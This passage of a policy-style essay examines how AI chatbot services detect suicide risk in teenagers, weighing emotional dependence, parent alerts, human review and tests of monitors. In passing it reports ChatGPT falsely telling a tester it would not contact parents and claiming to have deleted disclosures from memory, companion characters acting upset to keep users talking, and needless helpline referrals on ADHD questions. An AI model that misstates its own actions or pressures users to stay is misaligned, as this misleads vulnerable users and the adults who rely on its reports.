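The best argument for treating dependence as a risk factor comes from the interpersonal theory of suicide, which the psychologist Thomas Joiner proposed in 2005. It holds that people come to want to die when they feel both that they don't belong and that they are a burden to others, and have no hope that either will change. The ability to act on that wish develops separately. If a chatbot takes the place of friends and family, it could weaken a teenager's sense of belonging and so raise their chronic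 risk.

Isolation is worth worrying about. Adolescents and parents reported withdrawal from people as one of the changes in the day before a suicide attempt. In a Norwegian study, *The prospective association of adolescent loneliness and low resilience with anxiety*, adolescents who were often lonely had about 2.5 times the odds of anxiety in young adulthood as those who weren't lonely, after adjustment for other factors.

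Applying the theory to chatbots requires two more assumptions. The first is that dependence makes teenagers more isolated. Some teenagers on Reddit say it has, but their accounts can't show how often this happens. The second is that a bond with a chatbot doesn't itself satisfy the need to belong. The bond may satisfy that need for a while, or it may only make the lack of friends easier to bear.

Feeling like a burden, the other half of the theory, may lead to heavy chatbot use rather than result from it. One user in the 2026 Reddit study valued the chatbot because it never asked for anything in return, and a teenager who feels like a burden might well prefer a listener that can't get tired of them. Heavy use would then be a sign that the teenager already feels this way.

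About 2.9% of US adolescents report a suicide attempt in a given year. If emotional dependence on a chatbot tripled that risk, which would be a large effect, the rate among dependent teenagers would be 8.7% a year, or about one in 600 in any given week if attempts were spread evenly. A service that treated dependence alone as a crisis would therefore be wrong nearly every time.

### Some users feel better

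Companions also seem to help some people. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which 3% of adult students who used an AI companion said it had prevented them from attempting suicide. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that 90% of the users in that study were lonely, against 53% of comparable students, and suggests that companions may be a lifeline for students in acute distress. It also cites an experiment in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion. The 3% figure is self-reported and there was no comparison group, but it would be a mistake to ignore it.

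Relief and dependence can occur in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness and more problematic use. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by a chatbot tended to be less lonely at the next survey, but they also tended to become more anxious about socialising, which in turn predicted more loneliness.

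Teenagers also describe benefits. One practised romantic conversations with a character and then felt confident enough to tell a crush how they felt. Another, who had left school at 15 and seen many therapists, had found no reason to keep going until discovering Character.AI. A user like this second teenager would probably score high on every signal in the table of log measures.

Zuromski and colleagues worry that teenagers who find a chatbot supportive will put off telling a parent or seeing a professional while their symptoms get worse. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how often it happens.

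### The service's conflict of interest

Unlike a hospital that records a patient's past suicide attempts or lack of friends, a chatbot company may be partly responsible for the dependence it measures, and it may profit from that dependence through subscriptions or longer sessions.

The trial is good evidence that design affects use. People assigned the engaging voice spent 6.16 minutes a day with ChatGPT, about 40% more than the 4.35 minutes spent by those assigned text. Because the researchers assigned people at random, the design very probably caused the difference. If a company releases a more engaging voice and its teenage users' hours rise the next day, someone monitoring those hours learns more about the product than about the teenagers.

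Some companions also make it harder to leave. Users in the 2026 Reddit study described characters that acted upset when users said they would be away. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested the companion app Replika with simulated users who had problems such as depression. Curiosity was the main emotion in 40% of Replika's replies and caring in 21%, while disapproval was almost absent. Juneja and Lomidze think the curiosity keeps users talking, but it could also be what people expect from a friendly companion.

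OpenAI's handling of its own study is an example of this conflict. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the company's safety researchers thought of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. They weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The company didn't act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The criticism was partly fair, since the study couldn't show that long use caused harm. But a break reminder barely inconveniences users, so it shouldn't need that standard of proof. To its credit, OpenAI did run the study and publish the unwelcome results.

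The company also decides what counts as dependence. A slightly narrower definition would lower the 0.15% even if users' behavior stayed the same. A service should therefore publish its definition, keep reporting the old figure alongside any new one, and let outside researchers check both.

### What dependence alone can justify

Signs of dependence are enough to justify changes that do little harm if the monitor is wrong. The chatbot can suggest breaks, stop acting hurt when the user says goodbye, and ask about the user's friends. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people when a user says they prefer talking to the chatbot. It estimates that this update led to about 80% fewer replies that fall short of its guidelines on emotional reliance. The estimate doesn't show whether users became less dependent.

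A service should be much more careful about cutting off a user's access. Updates and outages already distress some attached teenagers, and a sudden ban would do the same to the users who rely on the chatbot most. Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. One minor quoted in the 2026 Reddit study wrote that they had lost an app that helped them manage their mental health. Others supported protections for minors but wanted time to adjust.

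For a dependent user, losing a favourite character or an old model is what Pisani would call a foreseeable change, and the provider usually knows the date in advance. It can warn users, let them keep their conversations, and watch more closely for suicidal messages in the days around the change.

Dependence can also affect how much weight the monitor should give other signals. If a user who seems to have nobody else makes a mild remark about not wanting to be here, the chatbot has more reason to ask directly about suicide. Without that remark, the same user's four-hour session the night before would not have been a reason to ask. Low dependence should not count as reassurance either, since Ruth shows no sign of dependence.

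Callum's longer sessions justify break reminders and a few questions about his friends. His remarks that other people would manage fine without him are more worrying, because they are close to what Joiner means by feeling like a burden. These remarks would be just as worrying if he used the chatbot for only ten minutes a week.

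## Choosing a response and deciding who is told

A break reminder does little harm if Callum doesn't need it. A police car outside his house at midnight could do a lot. A service has five main responses to a worrying conversation, from the mildest to the most drastic:

1. change the chatbot's reply, for example by having it ask directly about suicide
2. show a helpline number
3. have a trained reviewer read the conversation
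4. alert a parent or another adult
5. contact the emergency services

Software can do the first two within seconds, without anyone else learning what the user wrote. Human review takes longer and reduces the user's privacy somewhat. A service can't take back an alert or an emergency call, so it needs better evidence first.

### Present danger and accumulated pattern

Clinicians rate acute and chronic risk separately to choose care. A chat log isn't enough to rate either one fully, but it can show signs of present danger and a pattern that has built up over time. A service can base its response on both.

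| Present danger | No pattern on record | Steady pattern | Rising pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None visible | Ordinary replies | Occasional direct questions; encouragement to tell an adult; human review within a few days | A direct question in the next chat; human review within a day |
| Suicidal thoughts, with no plan or intent stated | A direct question and a helpline now; human review the same day | The same, and the reviewer also reads earlier messages | A direct question and a helpline now; review within the hour; a parent alert unless the reviewer finds a reason against it |
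| Intent, a current plan, preparations or a very recent attempt | A helpline now; review within minutes; an alert to a parent or another safe adult; emergency services if no adult can quickly reach the user | The same | The same |
| An attempt under way or about to happen | Emergency services at once, then a safe adult | The same | The same |

A steady pattern means repeated milder references at a fairly constant rate, or a past attempt. A rising pattern means the references have become more frequent or more serious. The response times are judgements, and nobody appears to have tested them.

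The bottom two rows are the same in every column. A long history can justify a faster response but should never justify a slower one. The first column also includes users whose history the service doesn't have, such as a girl who opened her account yesterday. Every user should be able to find a helpline number, including those in the top left cell.

Much of the difficulty is in the second row, where the response depends on how the user answers the chatbot's question. If she describes a plan, the third row applies. If she ignores the question, the reviewer should read the conversation sooner. A "no" is useful, but people with suicidal thoughts often deny them, so the review should still go ahead.

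### Four teenagers

Ruth stated an intention and a day in her message, and there were no earlier signs, so she belongs in the third row of the first column. She closed the app straight after writing it and may never see the chatbot's question or the helpline number. Only somebody outside the chat can reach her that night. A reviewer should read the message within minutes and alert a parent, unless the log suggests that the parent is a danger to her.

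Callum has made mild references at a steady rate for eleven weeks and has no plan. On most nights he is in the top row, under a steady pattern. The chatbot should sometimes ask him directly about suicide, and should encourage him to tell an adult he trusts. A reviewer should read his flagged messages within a few days. By default nobody alerts his parents, but the reviewer can decide to.

Leila is 16, and for eleven weeks her log looks like Callum's. On the Tuesday of week twelve, she writes that she has worked out a plan but hasn't decided whether to use it. She now needs the same response as Ruth, just as quickly. Her earlier messages may help the reviewer see what has changed and which adults she trusts.

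Tom is 15 and spends about five hours a night with an AI companion. He has stopped going to football and was distraught during a two-hour outage, but he has never mentioned self-harm or wanting to die. Dependence alone doesn't put him in the table's second column. The companion should ask about his friends and remind him to take breaks, but not send an alert.

Tom's hours are unusual, at least by ChatGPT's figures. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of teenage users chat for more than three hours without a break. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), OpenAI also found that nearly half of the teenagers who got a break reminder paused or ended the chat within five minutes. Many chats would have ended within five minutes anyway, and without a comparison group, the figure doesn't show how many teenagers stopped because of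 the reminder.

Break reminders can also fail to reach the heaviest users. In Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by a US nonprofit that reviews media for families, testers saw two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts. Both came in single chats of more than 150 messages. None came in three-hour sessions split across several chats. Tom could therefore avoid the reminders unintentionally by starting a new chat now and then.

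### Two simpler rules on the same four

An any-flag rule might alert a parent to every message that scores above 0.5. A repeat-count rule might send one alert after ten messages score above 0.4 within thirty days, then send no more for a month. Suppose 12 of Callum's 38 messages score above 0.5.

| | Any-flag rule | Repeat-count rule | Two-axis table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | One alert, at once | No alert | Review within minutes, then an alert |
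| Callum | 12 alerts in eleven weeks | Two alerts, around weeks 4 and 8 | Review within days, no alert by default |
| Leila | The same 12, then a 13th for the plan | The same two, and none for the plan | Review within minutes of the plan, then an alert |
| Tom | No alert | No alert | Break reminders and questions about friends |

The repeat-count rule fails Ruth. The any-flag rule catches her but still fails Leila in practice. By the time the thirteenth email arrives, Leila's mother has had twelve that look just like it, and she may have stopped opening them in week five.

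Running both rules together doesn't solve this, because neither distinguishes a plan from a remark about being tired of life. The alert has to depend on what the message contains as well as how many came before it.

### Two thresholds at one company

Instagram alerts a supervising parent when a teenager tries to search for suicide or self-harm terms a few times within a short period. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) explains that too many unnecessary alerts could make them less useful overall. Meta chose the threshold after analysing how people search and consulting its advisers on suicide and self-harm. The alerts began in four countries after the February announcement and reached supervising parents everywhere in August.

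Repetition is a sensible test for searches because the terms include the word "suicide", which a teenager might type for an essay or after reading the news. But a few searches in a short period are different from a long-term pattern. A boy who searches once a fortnight for six months would presumably never trigger an alert. Meta hasn't published how many searches trigger an alert, over what period, or what share of alerts turned out to be needless.

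Meta chose a much lower threshold for its chatbot. According to its July 2026 announcement, *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*, one clear reference to hurting oneself is enough, even a subtle one. An AI system flags conversations, and a person reads each one before Meta alerts a parent. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent anyway and accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary.

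Meta doesn't explain why one chat message can trigger an alert when one search can't. This is probably because a conversation contains far more evidence than a search term, and a reviewer can check that evidence. The lower threshold for chats therefore depends heavily on the reviewers. Meta ties the manual review to the period when it is still improving its detection, which suggests that the review may not be permanent. If the review ends and the threshold stays the same, needless alerts could rise sharply.

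"Clear" and "subtle" are also hard to apply together. Callum's remarks that other people would manage fine without him are subtle, and reviewers could disagree about whether they are clear. Meta prefers to alert when in doubt, so it would probably contact his parents in the first week or two. Meta doesn't disclose how long reviews take or how many flags its reviewers reject.

Meta is also building a way to contact the emergency services when a conversation suggests an imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide last year. It does not say how many of the people referred were in danger when responders arrived.

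### ChatGPT and Gemini

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described human review for users planning to harm others. For users who expressed suicidal intent, it described training ChatGPT to direct them to professional help and a helpline. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* announced parent alerts the following month. A small team of trained people reviews possible signs of self-harm, and OpenAI contacts parents if the team finds acute distress. HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025) adds that parents can opt out and that OpenAI would rather send an occasional false alarm than stay silent.

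OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* now describes the trigger as activity that may indicate serious self-harm concerns, which is a higher threshold than Meta's. Ruth and Leila would meet both thresholds as written, and Callum would probably meet only Meta's. A teenager can unlink their account from a parent's, but The Decoder reports that the parent then gets a notification. It also reports that the warning system can alert the emergency services if necessary.

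Adults can instead use Trusted Contact, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If the automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation themselves. Reviewers then decide whether to send a short notice. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) justifies the feature with evidence that social connection protects against suicide, and says the notice omits chat details to protect privacy.

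The person who gets the notice needs to know what to do. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises them to ask plainly about suicide and to try another route if they can't reach the user. It also says they aren't solely responsible for the user's safety.

Google seems to be planning something similar for children who use Gemini. In *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, Schenck (November 2026) reported finding unreleased text in the Google app that tells children Gemini will notify a parent about chats related to hurting themselves. Google may never release the feature, and the text doesn't show how serious a message must be to trigger a notification or whether a person would check it first.

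| Service | What triggers an alert | Human review first? | Who hears | What isn't public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram search | A few searches in a short period | None described | Supervising parent | The number, the period, the error rate |
| Meta AI | One clear reference, even if subtle; also ambiguous intent | Yes, for every flagged chat | Supervising parent | Review times, the error rate |
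| ChatGPT, under 18 | Acute distress or serious self-harm concerns; disordered eating since August 2026 | Yes | Linked parent | The exact threshold, the role of account history, the error rate |
| ChatGPT, adults | Talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern | Yes | One adult the user has chosen | The number of alerts, the error rate |
| Gemini (unreleased) | Chats related to hurting oneself | Unknown | Parent | Nearly everything |

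### A test of ChatGPT's parent alerts

Common Sense Media ran the most detailed public test of any of these systems. Its testers created more than a dozen free ChatGPT accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent's account. They then posed as teenagers in crisis and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating in explicit terms for anywhere from a few minutes to an hour, but no parent account received an alert.

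Two older accounts, which testers had used for weeks of prompts about mental health, did produce alerts. Before OpenAI launched its teen mode in August, one account produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. After the launch, the other produced two, each within an hour of the testers raising the topic. Neither later alert showed when the conversation had taken place, and neither was repeated as the conversations continued.

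Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on accumulated history rather than the severity of what a teenager writes. If so, ChatGPT's alerts work rather like the repeat-count rule and would miss Ruth. The assessment similarly notes that months of homework questions may not be the kind of history that counts.

The evidence also fits other explanations. OpenAI told the testers that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), the company uses that time to check that it isn't connecting a teenager to the wrong adult, and it has committed to sending alerts in under an hour once the link is active. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours.

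It didn't say how many accounts had been linked long enough. If 13 had, a system that alerts on one explicit conversation in five would have had only about a 5% chance of sending no alerts. If six had, the chance would have been about 26%. Such a system would still be a poor one. The accounts also differed in other ways. For example, the new ones were free, while the two later alerts came on a paid account.

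The widely reported figure of two alerts in 450 prompts is not a detection rate, and neither is two in 251, the number of prompts that psychiatrists judged to call for a crisis resource. Offering a crisis resource has a lower bar than telling a parent, and one alert can reasonably cover a whole evening's conversation. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) also discloses that the institute behind the test receives some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, though it says it keeps full editorial independence.

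The test also covered milder responses. On prompts about suicide and self-harm that called for a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a helpline fell from 88% before the launch to 77% after it. Across all the mental health prompts that called for one, the share of replies containing a question fell from nearly 100% to 13%. The drop in questions may be more serious, because asking about the user's safety is often the only way to find out which row of the table applies to her.

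Unnecessary referrals to crisis resources were also common. ChatGPT offered one in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed it. A teenager who keeps seeing a helpline number in answers to questions about concentration may not read it when she needs it.

OpenAI disputes that the test shows how its safeguards work. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports the company's reply that ChatGPT showed helplines to under-18s more often in its own larger data from the period of the test. The test results and OpenAI's data could both be accurate, since real teenagers don't send the prompts that testers do.

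### Reviewers and the one-hour target

OpenAI aims to review adult safety notifications in under an hour as well. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages. Hiring enough people for the average week may not fix that.

The service with a million weekly users and a false-positive rate of 0.1% gets about 2,350 flags a week, or 14 an hour. At five minutes a flag, one reviewer can read 12 an hour. Two reviewers on duty at all times therefore seem like plenty, since they provide 336 hours of cover a week for 196 hours of work.

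But flags won't arrive evenly. If they come at twice the average rate between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m., 28 arrive each hour and the two reviewers can read only 24. By 4 a.m., 24 conversations are waiting, and the newest will wait an hour. A third reviewer at night would clear the backlog. Sorting the queue by present danger is cheaper and helps even when the team is short of people, because a message like Ruth's then goes to the front however long the queue is, while Callum's conversations can wait until Thursday.

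Another limit of review is that the reviewer sees the same log as the software and usually can't phone the user to ask what she meant. Adding staff doesn't change this, so a second reviewer may be no better able than the first to interpret an ambiguous goodbye.

### False alarms in schools

For years, American schools have used software to scan students' documents, emails and messages for signs of danger, so they offer the closest evidence of what alerts do in practice. The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that Gaggle, one of the main products, had flagged more than 1,200 incidents over ten months in the school district of Lawrence, Kansas. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, and more than 200 came from homework.

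If about a third of the alerts were worth acting on, that is better than the 12% in the earlier example of a filter with a 1% false-positive rate. The comparison is rough because Gaggle's alerts also cover violence, drugs and nudity, and because an official who calls an alert a nonissue could be wrong. Districts and the companies rarely publish such counts.

Even a correct alert can have serious consequences. The Associated Press also reported that in Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those students may have needed urgent care, but the examination may have frightened others and taught them not to write anything down again.

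This kind of software has also had real successes. Ayer and colleagues (2023), of the research organisation RAND, interviewed people who worked with it, and some described students whom nobody had known to be at risk until an alert arrived. But the researchers found very little evidence on how accurate the software is or whether it prevents suicide. Stories of students it helped can't settle either question, because schools hear much less about those who stopped writing.

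### Confidentiality and what teenagers stop saying

Doctors who treat adolescents usually promise conditional confidentiality. They keep what the patient tells them private unless somebody is in serious danger, and they explain this limit at the start. A chatbot with parent alerts can offer the same confidentiality, but only if it is honest about the limit.

When Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT on one account linked to a parent, it falsely told the tester that it wouldn't contact parents. A teenager who discloses a plan because of that promise, and whose mother is then alerted, has good reason never to trust a chatbot's assurance again, and she might come to distrust counsellors too. The text planned for Gemini is better in this respect because the child knows from the start that someone else may be told.

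Schenck wonders whether such a warning would stop teenagers from sharing their problems at all. That is speculation about Gemini, but a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, provides some evidence from elsewhere. Nearly six in ten students said they didn't share their true thoughts online because they knew somebody might be monitoring them. The question wasn't about suicide, and students may not act the way they say they do in a survey.

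The best experiment is an old one from medicine. Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) had 562 Californian high school students listen to a recording of a doctor's visit and imagine themselves as the patient. Of those who heard the doctor promise complete confidentiality, 72% said they would come back, compared with 62% of those who heard the doctor explain that there were exceptions. The share was lower still among students who heard no promise of confidentiality.

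If we assume, very roughly, that parent alerts deter the same share of teenagers, about one in seven, then 86 of every 100 who would have told a chatbot about a suicide plan still would. The other 14 would miss the chatbot's questions and helpline number, but up to 86 would have an adult who knows about the plan. Alerting parents to suicide plans therefore seems to do more good than harm.

Alerting parents looks much worse for milder remarks. Many of those alerts would be false, and an alert that isn't urgent does less good. A teenager who stops talking openly after an alert may also not mention a plan three months later. This is the main reason not to alert Callum's parents by default, and to reserve parent alerts for the lower rows of the table and for patterns that are getting worse.

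### When the parent is the danger

Common Sense Media's testers played four teenagers, one of them a 14-year-old living with an abusive father. One of the test messages warned that contacting him would put her in serious danger. The assessment counts the missing alerts on all the test accounts against ChatGPT, but a reviewer who read that conversation would have had a good reason not to tell the father. The reviewer should still have made sure she got some help.

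OpenAI's identity checks don't solve this problem, because they can confirm that an adult is the girl's father but not that he is safe. Meta's announcement describes no exception for such homes. Before sending any alert, a reviewer should look for mentions of violence or threats by the person who would receive it. The chatbot can also ask whether there is an adult the user feels safe with. If the linked parent seems dangerous, the alternatives are another relative, a child protection service or, when the danger is immediate, the emergency services, who need to know about the parent before they arrive.

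An approach like Trusted Contact could partly solve this problem. A service could let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, when they set up the account, so that a reviewer would have somebody else to call. Some teenagers would choose badly, and a controlling parent might insist on being the only contact.

An alert that includes the transcript could reveal to a parent that their child is gay, or that the child has been complaining about them for months. Leaving out the messages protects the teenager from this. A parent still needs the time of the conversation to know whether the danger was ten minutes ago or last Friday, so a good alert would include it, along with the broad reason, what to ask and whom to phone.

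### The case for telling a parent early

A parent can stay up with a teenager all night, lock away dangerous items and ring the doctor in the morning, none of which a chatbot can do. But parents often can't act because they don't know about the risk. In the large Philadelphia study, half of them were unaware of their child's suicidal thoughts. Waiting for a second sign can also take too long, since a crisis may develop within hours.

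Parents may know something is wrong and still misjudge how bad it is. Sophie Rottenberg's parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, NPR reports, and at first assumed her job search was the cause. By Thanksgiving she had got worse, and she used the word "depression" for the first time. She was 29, so a parent alert wouldn't have covered her, and Trusted Contact didn't exist yet. Her parents might have learned sooner how serious things were if they had been notified, though it might have made no difference.

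A false alarm also does limited harm in many families. A mother might ask her son whether he is thinking about suicide, hear that the message was a song lyric, and have an awkward evening with him. Asking about suicide doesn't appear to raise the risk of it. Larry Magid, who runs the online safety organisation ConnectSafely, supports Meta's approach for roughly these reasons. He believes teenagers have a right to privacy, but parents need to know when their child may be at risk.

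For Ruth and Leila, this argument is strong enough to outweigh the loss of privacy, provided the parent is safe. It is weaker for Callum, because at any given point, waiting a few more days would probably do him little harm. He can have the chance to tell somebody himself first. If he hasn't done so after a month and the references continue, the service should tell him it is going to contact his mother, ask whether there is any reason it shouldn't, and then contact her.

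## Testing whether a monitor works

The response times proposed for Ruth, Callum and Leila are judgements, so a service that adopts them still has to test whether its monitor reaches the right teenagers in time.

### What to measure

Accuracy on single messages is a nearly useless measure of a monitor. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate.

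Sensitivity can also be misleading if the service counts messages instead of people. Suppose 100 teenagers disclose suicidal thoughts in a month, ten of them 50 times each and the other ninety once each. A monitor that catches every disclosure from the ten and none from the ninety has found 500 of the 590 disclosures, or 85%, but only 10% of the teenagers.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
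|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity per user | Share of users with a real disclosure whom the monitor flagged at least once | Flags that came days late |
| Alerts per 1,000 users | Alerts sent to parents or other adults in a set period | Whether the alerts were right |
| Predictive value after review | Share of the alerts sent that were right | Everyone the monitor missed |
| Lead time | Time between the alert and the crisis | Users who had a crisis and no alert |
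| Group differences | All of the above, by language, age and sex | Groups too small to measure |

No single measure is enough to show that a monitor works. A monitor that alerted every parent on the first day would have perfect sensitivity and a very long lead time, but it would not distinguish young people at risk from those who are not.

In the service with a million weekly users, the monitor flags 1,350 real disclosures and 999 false ones each week. If reviewers confirm 98% of the real ones and reject 95% of the false ones, and every confirmed flag leads to an alert, the service sends about 1.4 alerts per 1,000 users a week, and 96% of them are correct. Over a year, it sends two to three false alerts per 1,000 users. Review also lowers sensitivity from 90% to 88%.

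Lead time is the hardest to measure because the service seldom knows when a crisis happened, or whether one did. A practical substitute is the delay between the first clear disclosure and the alert. The share of alerts that arrive within an hour is a more useful summary of this delay than the average. If nine alerts take ten minutes and one takes three days, the average is over seven hours, which is far from any of the actual delays.

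Checking groups separately takes a lot of reading. If a monitor misses none of 30 confirmed cases in one language, the service can be fairly confident that it misses fewer than one in ten in that language. But if 0.15% of users make such a disclosure in a week, finding 30 cases in each language means reading a week of chats from a random sample of about 20,000 users of that language.

The service also has to decide which users to include when it measures the monitor's sensitivity. Common Sense Media's testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from ChatGPT accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They wrote about middle school and gave their age as 13, but ChatGPT never moved the accounts to its teen version. A sensitivity figure that covers only recognised teenage accounts would leave out teenagers registered as adults, who may have the least protection.

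### An audit of real conversations

Few companies have published anything close to these measures. The best example is a study of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the six researchers. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 20,000 real conversations and had a language model read each one four times for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. The model flagged 800 conversations, of which Ash's own safety classifier had caught 456. Clinicians read the other 344 and found real risk in 80.

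Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of those 80 conversations, and the three exceptions involved self-harm without suicidal intent. The researchers reasonably present this as a good result for the whole system. But for a monitor that has to alert a person, the 80 cases the classifier missed matter more. If all 456 of its detections were right, it caught 85% of the real cases among the flagged conversations, and if some were wrong, it caught a smaller share.

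To check for cases the language model had missed, the researchers also had clinicians read 600 random conversations without knowing the model's decisions. The clinicians found risk in six. The model had flagged all six, plus five others, so its predictive value was 54.5%. With only six cases, though, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 54% to 100%. The researchers put the upper limit for conversations with risk but no crisis resources at 0.5% of all conversations, which is half the 1% rate of risk that clinicians found in the sample.

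The audit counts conversations, so it can't show how many users the classifier missed altogether. It is still a good example for other services because clinicians read unflagged conversations.

### What the current tests cover

Most public tests use simulated users and grade the chatbot's replies.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from Spring Health, a mental health company. One language model plays 100 invented users, 90 of them at some risk of suicide, in two conversations each. A second model grades the chatbot by answering up to 35 questions about each conversation, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicide. Every conversation is in English and starts afresh. The test doesn't cover pop-ups or anything a human reviewer might do, so a chatbot with no monitor behind it could get a perfect score.

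Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, compared ratings from an earlier version with those of six clinicians on 90 conversations. The clinicians agreed fairly well with one another (0.77, where 1 is perfect), and the main grading model agreed with their majority view about as well (0.81). But the four grading models tested caught only 77% to 85% of the failures that the clinicians considered potentially very harmful. None of the invented users was under 18, and many were either more open or less open about their thoughts than the researchers had intended. This is a weakness because a monitor is most likely to miss reticent users.

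MIRROR-Eval, from October 2026, tests the apps that people actually use. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, describe it in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. They ran 960 conversations of 20 turns with eight chatbot set-ups, including three Character.AI characters. The six simulated users, two of them teenagers, had either suicidal thoughts or an explicit plan. These users also reflected Singapore's mix of languages, which few other tests attempt.

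The Character.AI characters fully recognised the risk in 62% to 88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 17% to 28% of those about a plan. A monitor needs to recognise plans more reliably than thoughts. Recognising the risk also did little to ensure a safe reply. Grok 4.3 recognised it in 85% of its conversations, yet 82.5% of them contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour. GPT-5.4 did all the grading, and the outside experts checked its definitions but not its verdicts, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

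SAFE-Teen has the most useful design for testing a monitor. Mock and colleagues copied each simulated conversation at a chosen point, then continued the copies with different replies from the teenager. Without the safety prompt, failures on emotional dependence were 17.6 percentage points more common when the teenager turned down outside help than when they accepted it.

They also looked at the reasoning that nine chatbots wrote before replying. When a chatbot missed a risk in its reasoning, 66% of the replies failed. When it noted the risk but planned only some of the necessary steps, 58% failed, compared with 14% when it planned all of them. The cases where a chatbot noticed the risk may have been easier, and another model did the labelling. Even so, these results are a reason not to spend the whole budget on detection.

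Only Common Sense Media's test, of these four, checked whether an alert reached a parent, and none did on the new accounts. Its testers also graded replies to 390 mental health prompts before and after the launch of the teen version. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource 88% of the time in both periods when a prompt about suicide and self-harm called for one, below the group's standard of 95%. The periods were consecutive, so a change in the underlying model could account for some of the differences between them. The group did not measure how well its graders agreed.

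| Test | Users | What it grades | More than one conversation? | Alerts to people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | 100 simulated | Replies | No | No |
| MIRROR-Eval | Six simulated, two of them teenagers | Replies | No | No |
| SAFE-Teen | Simulated teenagers in 106 scenarios | Replies | No | No |
| Common Sense Media | Testers posing as teenagers | Replies and parent alerts | Partly; some accounts had weeks of history | Yes |
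| Ash audit | Real | Classifier and replies | No | No |

OpenAI's tests of its safety summaries did cover several conversations, but they too graded ChatGPT's replies.

During Common Sense Media's testing, a tester described signs of psychosis to ChatGPT, then claimed to have been joking and asked it to forget the disclosures. ChatGPT replied that it had removed them from memory. A monitor should keep its record of past signals despite such a request, and testers can check this only by returning to the same account later.

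### A paired test

None of these tests can show whether a monitor gives the right weight to a single disclosure and to a long history. A paired test could, because it varies the history and the final message separately. Testers send the same final message after different histories, then different final messages after the same history.

Suppose there are three histories. The first is five months of chemistry homework. The second has nine mild remarks in the past thirty days, each scoring 0.45. The third is the same as the second, plus a tenth remark made a week ago. Each history ends with one of three messages: a homework question, another mild remark scoring 0.45, or a stated plan that names a day, scoring 0.96.

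The three rules are the ones already tried on Ruth, Callum, Leila and Tom. The any-flag rule alerts when any message scores above 0.5. The repeat-count rule alerts on the tenth message that scores above 0.4 in thirty days, at most once a month.

| Pair | Right result | Any-flag rule | Repeat-count rule | Two-axis table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan, after homework or after nine remarks | Review within minutes both times | Alert both times | Alert only after the nine remarks | Right |
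| A mild remark, after homework or after nine remarks | Ordinary reply after homework; a direct question and review within days after the remarks | No alert either time | Alert only after the nine remarks | Right |
| Nine remarks, then a homework question or the plan | Nothing new for homework; review within minutes for the plan | Alert only for the plan | Alert only for the plan | Right |
| Ten remarks, then a homework question or the plan | The same | Alert only for the plan | No alert either time | Right |

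The repeat-count rule gets the third pair right only because the plan happens to be the tenth message it counts. With one more remark in the history, the rule would already have issued its one alert for the month and would not flag the plan. Testers should therefore use histories on both sides of any threshold.

The any-flag rule does suspiciously well, failing only the second pair. These histories contain no message scoring above 0.5, so testing on them doesn't show the dozen alerts Callum's mother would have received. Testers also need to count alerts per 1,000 users.

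The two-axis table gets every message right because the test's correct answers come from the table. Running the test on a real monitor would show whether it can put messages in the correct row, which is far less certain.

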